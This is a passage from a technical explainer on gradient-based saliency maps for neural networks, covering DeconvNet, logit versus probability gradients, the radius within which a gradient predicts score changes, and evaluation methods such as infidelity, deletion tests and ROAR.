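In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a different method, DeconvNet, to trace a network's activity back to the pixels. They picked one unit inside the network, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse to recover the pattern that had activated the unit. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same calculation as backpropagation. The two methods agree at convolutional layers. They also agree at max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, because both send the signal back to where that value came from.

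They differ only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks a signal if the unit's sum was negative in the forward pass. DeconvNet blocks it if the backward signal is itself negative, whatever happened in the forward pass. In the small network above, DeconvNet always lets the 3 through and always blocks the −2:

| Input | Units with a positive sum | Score | Gradient | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | both | 10 | (4, −5) | (6, −3) |
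| (2, 1) | first only | 9 | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| (1, 4) | second only | −2 | (−2, −2) | (6, −3) |

DeconvNet gives the same result for all three inputs. At (1, 4), that result has the wrong sign for x₁, since raising x₁ there lowers the score. DeconvNet pictures are therefore not gradients, and the Taylor model's accuracy for small changes doesn't extend to them. In a real network, the image changes the result's overall strength, but otherwise affects it only through the positions recorded at the pooling layers.

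### Finding objects is not predicting scores

Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for randomly selected test images, then used such maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest (ILSVRC-2013). Entrants had five guesses to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. For each guess, the team took the brightest 5 per cent of the map as a sample of the object and the darkest 30 per cent as a sample of the background. GraphCut, an existing segmentation program, used the colours of these samples to divide the whole image into object and background. The team then drew the box around the largest connected piece of object.

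The error was 46.4 per cent. The team's entry from the previous year had an error of 50.0 per cent on the same data, although it was trained on images with boxes drawn on them. The winner, which was also trained on images with boxes, had an error of 29.9 per cent. An error of 46.4 per cent was a good result for a network trained only on class labels, and it shows that the gradient contains information about where objects are.

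This is much weaker evidence that the gradient predicts the score. The map affects the box only through its ranking of the pixels. If every entry of the gradient were ten times too large, or had the wrong sign, the box would be the same, but every predicted change in the score would be wrong. The box also depends heavily on GraphCut, which spreads a few bright spots over a whole object of similar colour.

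The classifier may also not be using the object at all. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a hypothetical data set in which only the polar bear photographs contain snow. A classifier could label all the polar bear photographs correctly by detecting snow. A map that correctly highlighted the snow would then fail the localisation test, while a misleading map that highlighted the bear would pass.

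In ImageNet photographs, a pixel can also easily fall inside the box around the object by chance. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that a randomly chosen pixel did so 61 per cent of the time. The brightest pixel of the plain gradient map did so 82 per cent of the time on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but only 58 to 65 per cent on four transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They also used a stricter measure, the share of the map's total brightness inside the object's exact outline. The gradient scored 0.44 on ResNet-50 and 0.28 to 0.32 on the transformers, compared with 0.18 for a random map. The gradient does better than chance on this measure, but most of its brightness lies outside the object. Neither measure can show whether the gradient is misleading in those cases or the networks really do use the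 background.

Two recent medical studies measured localisation and dependence on the classifier separately, though for other kinds of map. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier so that its maps would move with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses gradients at an inner layer. Their brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36 per cent of scans, up from 27 per cent. Akter and colleagues also removed or restored parts of each scan in the order they ranked on the map, and measured how the classifier's output changed. One such measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested a new kind of map on three networks.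 On all three, the map agreed better with radiologists' boxes, at least by a loose standard of overlap, but agreed less with the effect of covering parts of the image.

### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated a probability. They explained this choice when describing a related experiment, in which they generated an image from scratch by repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score of a class. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the logits of other classes fall, and they wanted the image to show only the dog. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were less clear.

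The two gradients have a simple relationship. Write z_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the last term is Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)∇zⱼ divided by Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ. Therefore

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ,

the gradient of the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. The gradient of the probability itself is p_c times this vector, so it has the same direction and gives the same map, only dimmer.

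Subtracting the weighted mean can change the sign of the gradient. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and brightening a certain pixel raises their logits at rates of 5, 6 and 4. The mean of these rates, weighted by probability, is 5.1. The first class's logit rises at a rate of 5, but its log-probability falls at a rate of 0.1, because the second class's logit rises faster. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a feature raises every logit at the same rate. Such a feature may dominate the logit's saliency map although it has no effect on any probability.

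Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general objection. Adding any function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain the factor exp(g), which cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g. In the small network above, suppose S is the logit of one class and the logit of the other is 0. Adding 5x₂ to both changes the first logit's gradient at (3, 2) from (4, −5) to (4, 0), so the second feature disappears from the saliency map although the classifier's probabilities are the same.

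This manipulation leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas the fine ripples discussed earlier alter them slightly. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied it to VGG19, an image network. After the same quantity was added to all the logits, the logit-based heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while the probability-based heatmaps did not change.

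Nobody tampers with most classifiers, and their logit gradients often look sensible. But the usual training loss, −log p_c for the correct class, depends only on probabilities, so it does not directly prevent training from adding the same function of the input to every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that logit gradients look sensible because the logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like. They tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made this image model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from the networks with a better image model identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, perhaps partly because they are less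 noisy. But a clear and plausible map is weak evidence about the decision rule of the network it came from if another network's map identifies that network's unimportant pixels better.

Srinivas and Fleuret advised practitioners to avoid logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas also generally preferred probabilities, but they made an exception for methods that suffer from saturation. When p_c is 0.999, the gradient of the probability is at most about a thousandth of the largest difference between two logit gradients, and taking the logarithm doesn't help. The log-odds, log[p_c/(1 − p_c)], avoid both difficulties. Dividing the gradient of the probability by p_c(1 − p_c) gives their gradient, which is

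∇z_c − Σ_{j≠c} pⱼ∇zⱼ/(1 − p_c),

the class's logit gradient minus the weighted mean for the *other* classes. Any common function cancels, and the result need not shrink as the classifier becomes certain. For the pixel in the three-class example it is 5 − 5.33 = −0.33. If the question is why the classifier chose one class over a particular rival, the difference between their two logits has the same advantages.

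A saliency map is hard to interpret unless the analyst states which score it explains. The 2024 backdoor benchmark found that papers in this field often leave this unclear, and that the performance of gradient methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities. Logits did better at localisation, which may help explain their popularity. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the logit as the score for classifiers with several classes.

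### Current uses

For images, the plain gradient now serves mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Nishankar and colleagues included it among 13 methods on eight networks. Katakam tested it on synthetic images of 8 × 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape determined the class. When the shape was brighter than its surroundings, the brightest pixel of the gradient map fell on it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for random maps. When the shape instead multiplied the random background, the figures were 30 and 7 per cent. On realistic rendered scenes, the gradient map overlapped the relevant objects no more than a random map did (0.124 against 0.130).

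Researchers also compute gradients for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A token can't be changed slightly, but the model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and the score has a gradient with respect to those numbers. This gives each token a vector of derivatives, which analysts must reduce to one number. They can take the vector's length or use gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. Under the Taylor model, this sum is how much the score would fall if the embedding were set to zero, which is not a small change.

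*ABLE* (2026) uses gradient × input to compare language models by the question words that affect their answers, with the log-probability of each answer option as the score. One reason for the choice was cost, since it takes a single forward and backward pass. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that rate patients' risk as HIGH or LOW. It uses the log-odds of the two answers and keeps the signs, so its maps show which words push towards HIGH and which towards LOW. (It multiplies gradients by activations inside the model, not only by the input embeddings.)

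Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, tested the length of the logit's gradient as a token score on six open models with one to four billion parameters. They replaced the embeddings of the 5, 10 or 20 per cent highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. For all six models and both text collections, the drop was roughly three to six times as large as for random tokens. This is good evidence for the *ranking*, even under large changes, but they did not compare the size of the drop with the gradient's prediction. A second score, which measures how strongly a token can shift the whole predicted distribution, did slightly better in all twelve comparisons. Unlike the logit's gradient, this score is unaffected by anything added equally to all logits. That may explain the gap, but they did not test the log-probability's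 gradient, which would be needed to find out.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) used the gradient to study why a language model responds differently to prompts that mean the same thing. They took the length of the gradient times the distance between the model's internal representations of two prompts as an upper bound on the difference in log-probability. This bound holds for the first-order Taylor approximation, but it holds for the actual difference only if the representations are close enough for the approximation to be accurate. Liu and Chu assumed they were close enough because the prompts had the same meaning, yet in Llama 3.2 3B they measured a distance that grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

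## Working out how far from the input the gradient holds

The distance an input can move before its gradient no longer approximates the change in score depends on how the score varies around that input. One can calculate this distance for some classifiers and, for the rest, estimate it by changing the input and rerunning the classifier.

### Scores with no useful gradient

Suppose a decision tree gives loan applicants a score of 0.2 if their income is below 30,000 and 0.7 otherwise. For an applicant who earns 29,000, the derivative with respect to income is zero, so the Taylor model predicts that a rise in income won't change the score. The prediction is right for a rise of less than 1,000 and wrong by 0.5 for a rise of 1,000 or more. The derivative doesn't exist at the threshold. A fall of h from 30,000 lowers the score by 0.5, so the difference quotient is 0.5/h, which grows without limit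 as h shrinks.

Averaging 500 trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the gradient is still zero between steps and undefined at each one. If a classifier outputs only a label, and we score that label as 1 for the class in question and 0 for any other, its output also changes only in steps. The zero gradient of such a model is correct up to the nearest threshold, but it doesn't show where that threshold is.

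The output of a ReLU network is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at creases. A gradient computed exactly on a crease does not hold over any distance. Software still returns a number there, usually by taking the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0. It therefore computes a derivative of 0 for max(0, x) − max(0, −x) at x = 0, although this function equals x everywhere and has a slope of 1. Inputs often lie very near a crease, though seldom exactly on one.

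Saturation causes more trouble in practice. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to criticise gradient explanations. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives the only feature no credit, even though the score would be 0 if the feature were 0. This breaks the rule they proposed, that if an input and a reference input differ in one feature and get different scores, the explanation must give that feature some credit.

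The gradient at x = 2 exactly predicts the effect of any increase, and of any decrease of up to 1. The rule concerns the effect of a decrease of 2, all the way to the reference input, which the gradient does not measure. Sundararajan and colleagues instead proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over the path between the two inputs. The example is a good argument against reading a zero entry as proof that a feature played no part in the prediction, but a weaker one against using the gradient for changes smaller than 1.

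*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports the same flattening in Google's Inception image classifier. The experiment multiplied the brightness of each image by a factor α between 0 and 1, and for most images the score had levelled off by α = 0.2. This also happened for images whose final score was well below 1, and in layers inside the network, so the upper limit on probabilities can't be the only cause. For these images, the gradient at full brightness predicts that dimming will have almost no effect, and that prediction holds until the image is nearly black.

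### An error bound for smooth scores

If the score has second derivatives, a short calculation shows how fast the Taylor model can go wrong. Let g(t) = f(x + tδ) be the score along the straight line from the input, at t = 0, to the changed input, at t = 1. Its slope at the start, g′(0) = ∇f(x)·δ, is the change that the gradient predicts. Its second derivative is g″(t) = δᵀH(x + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian. Integration by parts gives the exact error:

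f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(x + tδ)δ dt.

Now suppose the curvature never exceeds M along the line, meaning that |δᵀHδ| ≤ M‖δ‖² at every point on it. The integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is ½, so

|error| ≤ (M/2)‖δ‖².

Whether such an error matters depends on the size of the predicted change. In a direction where the score has slope s, the predicted change is s‖δ‖, and the error is at most M‖δ‖/(2s) of it. This fraction stays below a tolerance τ as long as

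‖δ‖ ≤ 2τs/M.

With a slope of 1, a curvature bound of 4 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the radius is 2 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.05. At that distance the gradient predicts a change of 0.05 and the error is at most 0.005.

The radius shrinks with the slope. If two features have gradient entries of 1 and 0.01 and the same curvature bound of 4, their radii are 0.05 and 0.0005. The gradient is therefore least reliable for the features that rank as unimportant. For these it is often better to set the tolerance in units of the score. The error then stays within ε while ‖δ‖ ≤ √(2ε/M). For ε = 0.005 and M = 4, this radius is 0.05 in every direction, whatever the slope.

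The hard part is finding M. A second round of backpropagation, applied to the gradient, multiplies the Hessian by any chosen vector without computing the whole matrix. Repeating this with the result, rescaled each time, normally converges to the direction of greatest curvature. For a single direction u of length 1, three runs of the classifier are enough for an estimate:

[f(x + hu) − 2f(x) + f(x − hu)]/h².

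Both calculations measure the curvature at or very near the input, but the bound depends on the maximum curvature over the whole line. Using the maximum over all possible inputs is safe, but often gives a smaller radius than necessary. For the logistic score at x = 4, it gives a radius of 0.037 at a tolerance of 10 per cent, although the gradient's estimate stays within that tolerance for decreases in x of up to about 0.2.

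### The linear regions of ReLU networks

In a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, the logit is an exactly linear function of the input as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so an estimate of M at the input would be zero, and the bound would wrongly imply that the gradient holds at any distance. The relevant limit is the distance to the nearest crease, where a unit switches.

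Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, showed how to calculate the radius within which the gradient stays exact. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex region with flat faces, and each face lies on the surface where one hidden unit's weighted sum z equals zero. Because z is linear in the input within the region, the distance to that surface is |z|/‖∇z‖. The radius is the smallest such distance over all hidden units. In the small network from the backpropagation example, the two sums at the input (3, 2) are 2x₁ − x₂ = 4 and x₁ + x₂ − 4 = 1. The distances are 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the gradient (4, −5) is exact for every change shorter than about 0.71.

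Convexity also makes it easy to find the edge in a chosen direction. If the far end of a step has the same on/off pattern as the input, the logit is linear all the way between them. One can therefore try a step long enough to change the pattern, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the edge. Twenty halvings, each requiring one run of the network, locate the edge to within a millionth of the original step. Logits and differences between logits are linear inside a region, but probabilities are not, because softmax is nonlinear.

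The measured regions are very small. Lee and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and calculated the radius for each of 10,000 test images. The median was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two test images lay in the same region. These radii are for the worst direction. If only one pixel changes, the median guaranteed range is 0.0053, whichever pixel it is. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a pixel can change by one step within that range, but not by two. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of a Japanese vowel, the median radius was 0.00006.

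Larger networks should have smaller regions, since every extra unit adds a crease. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average distance to the nearest crease is at least a constant divided by the number of hidden units. In several networks they trained on MNIST, the average distance multiplied by the number of units stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training. For three layers of 64 units, that is a distance of between 0.002 and 0.008. They also counted regions along straight lines through the origin and a training image, and found about as many regions as units, far fewer than the theoretical maximum.

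A gradient may still be useful beyond a distance of 0.0006, because the Taylor model's error is zero at the crease and grows in proportion to the distance beyond it and the change in slope. For example, a copy of the curve x² could be made of straight pieces 0.001 wide. Near x = 0.5, the nearest crease is at most 0.0005 away, but the gradient predicts the change in output to within 10 per cent for input changes of up to about 0.1, or about a hundred pieces. The distance to the nearest crease is therefore a safe radius, but the useful radius may be much larger. Finding the useful radius requires a measurement that harmless creases don't affect.

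### Measurements of local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error of the Taylor model directly. They took the largest gap between the actual and predicted loss over all changes δ in which no pixel moves by more than ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|.

The loss ℓ is −log p for the correct class, so γ is also the largest error in predicting that class's log-probability, though not its logit. The search for the maximum used 50 gradient steps and can miss it, so the measured values are lower bounds on γ.

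Their networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and were trained adversarially, meaning that the training program altered each image to increase the loss before the network learned from it. When the program used only one or two gradient steps to alter each image, γ was around 10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. An error of 10 in a log-probability makes the predicted probability wrong by a factor of about 22,000. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1, a factor of 1.1. The weaker training had produced networks whose gradients predicted the loss poorly, which made them look safe against attacks that follow the gradient. These cases are extreme and don't give a value of γ for a network with ordinary training.

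In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) studied Swin, a transformer with smooth units, on ImageNet photographs. For each image, they divided the largest curvature of the loss by the length of its gradient. The result is M/s for the steepest direction, so the radius at a tolerance of 10 per cent is 0.2 divided by this ratio. The ratio averaged about 10,000 after ordinary training and 2.2 after adversarial training, which gives radii of 0.00002 and 0.09. Even the larger radius is small for an image of about 150,000 numbers, since changing every number by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1.5.

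The figure for ordinary training needs some caution. The standard deviation was ten times the mean, so a few images with extreme curvature dominate the mean, and the radius for a typical image is probably larger. The ratio also combines the steepest slope with the greatest curvature, which may lie in different directions. But it uses the curvature only at the image, and curvature can increase nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to have small gradients and found that its curvature was low at the images but rose sharply a short distance towards altered images designed to cause errors.

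The loss stays much closer to a straight line when the changes are random. The same researchers altered each image twice with random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel, and compared the loss at a point between the two altered images with a straight line between their losses. For the ordinary network, the gap had a geometric mean of about 0.005 and a root mean square of 0.06. The loss can therefore curve extremely sharply in the worst direction and be almost straight along most others. But the gap would also be small if random noise hardly affected the loss, so a small gap doesn't show that the gradient predicts the effect of the noise well.

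Curvature also depends on how long training lasts. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) measured how quickly the derivatives of the loss grow from one order to the next, up to the fourth. If each were exactly e^λ times the one before, M/s would be about e^λ, and the radius at 10 per cent would be 0.2e^−λ. Poschl trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with 30 per cent of the training labels wrong. After the 15th pass through the data, λ rose from 1.63 to 2.24 with no improvement in test error. By this rough conversion, the radius fell by almost half, from 0.039 to 0.021.

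The pattern doesn't hold on MNIST, where Poschl found that wrong labels lowered λ. Poschl also equates λ with minus the logarithm of the Taylor series' radius of convergence, but that is true only if the nth derivative is first divided by n!, and the definition of λ leaves out this division.

### One point in a large space

Statisticians have made a broader complaint about derivatives. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, criticised modellers who change one input at a time and hold the others fixed. They gave a geometric argument. Let each of n inputs range from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube, and start at its centre. Moving one input at a time by up to ½ reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points visited lie inside the ball of radius ½ that touches the faces, and the ball's share of the cube is

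πⁿᐟ² / (2ⁿ Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(n/2 + 1) = (n/2)! for even n.

| Number of inputs | Ball's share of the cube | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.000000025 | 2.24 |

Even this overstates how much of the ball the method covers, because the points tested lie on n lines, which have no volume. A gradient covers only the region immediately around the centre.

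Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) repeated the argument in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* and reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. They judged that 42 per cent of the papers failed to explore the input space properly. In their view, first derivatives are a valid measure of sensitivity only for linear models, because in any other model they change with the point at which they are calculated.

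That verdict is too strong for local explanations. Saltelli and colleagues studied how uncertainty in all the inputs affects a model's output, which requires the whole cube, whereas a gradient explanation concerns one prediction. Much of the cube may also be irrelevant to a classifier, since most combinations of pixel values look like television static. The geometry becomes a real objection when someone uses the gradient at one input to describe the model in general, or to predict what happens when many features change together.

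The gradient can mispredict the effect of changing several features together even if it accurately predicts the effect of changing each one alone. For example, the score f = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂ has the gradient (1, 1) at the origin. If only one feature changes from there, the product x₁x₂ stays zero, so the gradient predicts the score exactly at any distance. If both features rise by 0.5, the gradient predicts an increase of 1, but the score rises by 2.25.

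### Measuring the radius in practice

Anyone who can run a classifier and compute its gradient can measure how far the gradient holds:

1. Choose the score, the tolerance and the largest change of interest. Leave out impossible inputs, such as negative brightness or half an epoxide.
2. Compute the gradient at the input once, and keep it fixed.
3. Choose directions to test: along the gradient and against it, then up and down the axis of each feature that the explanation mentions. Add a few features with entries near zero and some joint changes.
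4. In each direction u of length 1, run the classifier at x + ru, starting with a very small r and doubling it each time. Doubling covers a wide range cheaply, which matters because the radius may be 1 or 0.00002.
5. Plot the actual change in the score against the predicted change, r∇f(x)·u. Accurate predictions lie on the diagonal. Record the distance at which the curve *first* leaves the tolerance, since it may cross the diagonal again later by coincidence.

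With ten features and fifteen step sizes, testing both ways along the gradient and each feature axis takes 330 runs. At very small steps, rounding can look like error in the linear approximation. 32-bit arithmetic represents a logit near 10 only to about 0.000001, so measuring smaller changes requires 64-bit.

The small ReLU network at (3, 2) shows what the results look like.

| Direction of the change | Distance to the first crease | Distance at which the error reaches 10% |
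|---|---|---|
| x₁ up | none | none |
| x₁ down | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| x₂ up | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| x₂ down | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Along the gradient | 6.40 | none |
| Against the gradient | 1.97 | 2.20 |
| Both features down equally | 0.71 | 0.73 |

If both features fall by 1, as in the last row, the gradient predicts that the score will rise from 10 to 11, but the score falls to 9. Testing only the axes and the gradient direction would miss this error and wrongly suggest that the gradient is exact up to a distance of 1.

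Trying every direction is easy with two features but impossible with 150,000, and the results for Swin suggest that random directions will usually miss the worst ones. A better method is to search for the worst directions, as Qin and colleagues did, by adjusting the change to the input step by step to widen the gap between the predicted and actual score. In a ReLU network, one can also move the input directly towards the nearest crease. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that a study of feature attributions should report. For a gradient explanation, the study could report the measured radius, the tolerance and the directions tested.

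## Testing the gradient's predictions against real changes

A measured radius applies only to one input and the directions tested there. To judge gradients more generally and compare them with other explanations, researchers apply a chosen set of changes to many inputs and check each real change in the score against the predicted one. Much of the disagreement about gradients comes from which changes researchers choose.

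### Infidelity and Sensitivity-n

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure of prediction error called infidelity. Let an explanation give the features the weights Φ, and let I be a random change that we subtract from the input. The explanation predicts that the score will fall by I·Φ. The infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction,

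infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where E is the average over the chosen distribution of changes. For a gradient explanation, Φ is ∇f(x).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) defined a property called Sensitivity-n in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. An explanation satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their contributions add up to the fall in the score when all n are removed together. In their experiments, the researchers removed features by setting them to zero. For the gradient, each feature's contribution is its partial derivative multiplied by its value (gradient × input).

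The small ReLU network from the backpropagation example illustrates both measures. At (3, 2), its score is 10 and its gradient is (4, −5), so the predicted contributions of the two inputs are 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × (−5) = −10.

| Feature removed | Real fall in the score | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 12 | 12.7 |
| x₂ | −8 (a rise) | −10 | −5.3 |
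| both | 10 | 2 | 7.3 |

The gradient violates Sensitivity-1, since it is off by 2 for each single feature, and Sensitivity-2, since it is off by 8 when both features are removed. If the three removals are equally likely, its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 64)/3 = 24. This number is hard to interpret by itself because it is in squared units of the score. For comparison, zero weights, which predict that the score never changes, have an infidelity of 88. The best possible weights, (4.22, −2.67), have an infidelity of 7.1, so about 7 of the gradient's 24 is error that no pair of weights could avoid. If each removal took away only a tenth of a feature's value, the input would stay inside its linear region and the gradient's infidelity would be exactly 0.

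Yeh and colleagues derived a formula for the best weights, which is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the actual falls in the classifier's output on the changes to its input. When each change affects a single feature and its size shrinks to zero, the best weights tend to the gradient. The gradient therefore has the lowest infidelity when the changes are small enough, but another explanation will usually have a lower one when they are large. As the changes shrink, the infidelity of every fixed explanation tends to zero, even if its weights are all zero, so a low infidelity can mislead unless the zero-weight value is reported next to it.

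Yeh and colleagues used large changes in their experiments. On handwritten digits from MNIST, where each change replaced the whole image with a noisy baseline, the gradient's infidelity was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for weights fitted to those changes. On ImageNet photographs, where the changes removed square patches, gradient × input had an infidelity of 0.25 and the fitted weights had 0.04. The fitted weights were bound to have the lowest infidelity because they were optimised for it, but the size of the gap indicates how much accuracy a local slope loses over such large changes.

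They also tested whether infidelity affects how well people can use an explanation. They trained one classifier that relied on a picture and another that relied on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from the explanations which of the two each classifier used. With gradients, people were right 47 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. With weights fitted to the effect of removing the picture or the caption, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The experiment is small, with 32 answers for each type of explanation, and it favours the fitted weights because they were fitted to the same change that participants had to judge.

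An image has too many sets of n pixels to check Sensitivity-n on all of them, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of each size, up to about 80 per cent of the features. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and real falls in the output, and averaged it over a thousand inputs from each data set. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, whereas errors of scale greatly increase infidelity.

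They proved that gradient × input and the four other methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n only if the model is linear, in which case the methods are identical. A shallow network that classified film reviews came close to this case, with a correlation near its maximum for almost all set sizes. But on Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's contribution.

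### Deletion tests

The best-known tests of saliency maps use only the ranking, not the predicted size of the change. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the map. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares in order, 15.7 per cent of the image, with random colours and recorded the average fall in the score as they went. If the map is good, the score should fall fast. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets and repeated the random replacement ten times.

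The gradient came last of the three methods on all three data sets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score itself among the pixels by passing shares of it backwards through the network, came first, and DeconvNet came second. On one data set, SUN397, changing squares chosen using the gradient lowered the score less than changing squares chosen at random. With the same network, the gradient had done better than random, at least at first, on images from MIT Places, the collection the network was trained on. Samek, Binder and colleagues suggested that the SUN397 images lay outside the region where training had shaped the function, so its slopes there meant little.

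Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found the same order for text. They deleted the words ranked most important from 4,154 newsgroup posts, and accuracy fell further with LRP's rankings than with the gradient's. They illustrated the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The gradient is large on the flowers because changing them in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. But the flowers are not evidence for "rooster", so painting over them with random colours would not necessarily lower the score.

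That example also shows why a deletion test is a harsh test of the gradient as a predictor. The Taylor model predicts whether a particular change in colour will cause a rise, a fall or no effect. The deletion tests ranked squares by the absolute size of the derivatives and then made a random change, without multiplying the gradient by that change. The result is therefore evidence against treating large gradients as a sign of importance, but much weaker evidence about the Taylor model.

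### Inputs the classifier never saw

A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the classifier has lost important information or just because the image is strange. Samek, Binder and colleagues considered gentler replacements, such as blurring or the average colour. Comparing each map's order with a random order of replacing squares also helps somewhat, since random replacements make the image strange too. But the replaced squares form different shapes under different maps, and a classifier may react to the shape.

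In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels of ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first network had never learned to use it in that form.

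Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), makes retraining part of the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

A good map identifies the informative pixels, so lower accuracy after removing the pixels it highlights indicates a better map. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, accuracy was as follows.

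| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| By an edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| By the gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| By SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The gradient did worse than chance on all three data sets. Integrated gradients did worse still, so the failure was not limited to methods that consider only an infinitesimal neighborhood of the input. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients at 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than any method that used a single gradient.

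The gradient did worse than a random ordering partly because of how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used the signed derivative, so a pixel with a large negative derivative came last, although changing it would affect the score strongly. When they squared the derivatives first, the gradient did slightly better than random, which is still a weak result but a fairer summary of its performance.

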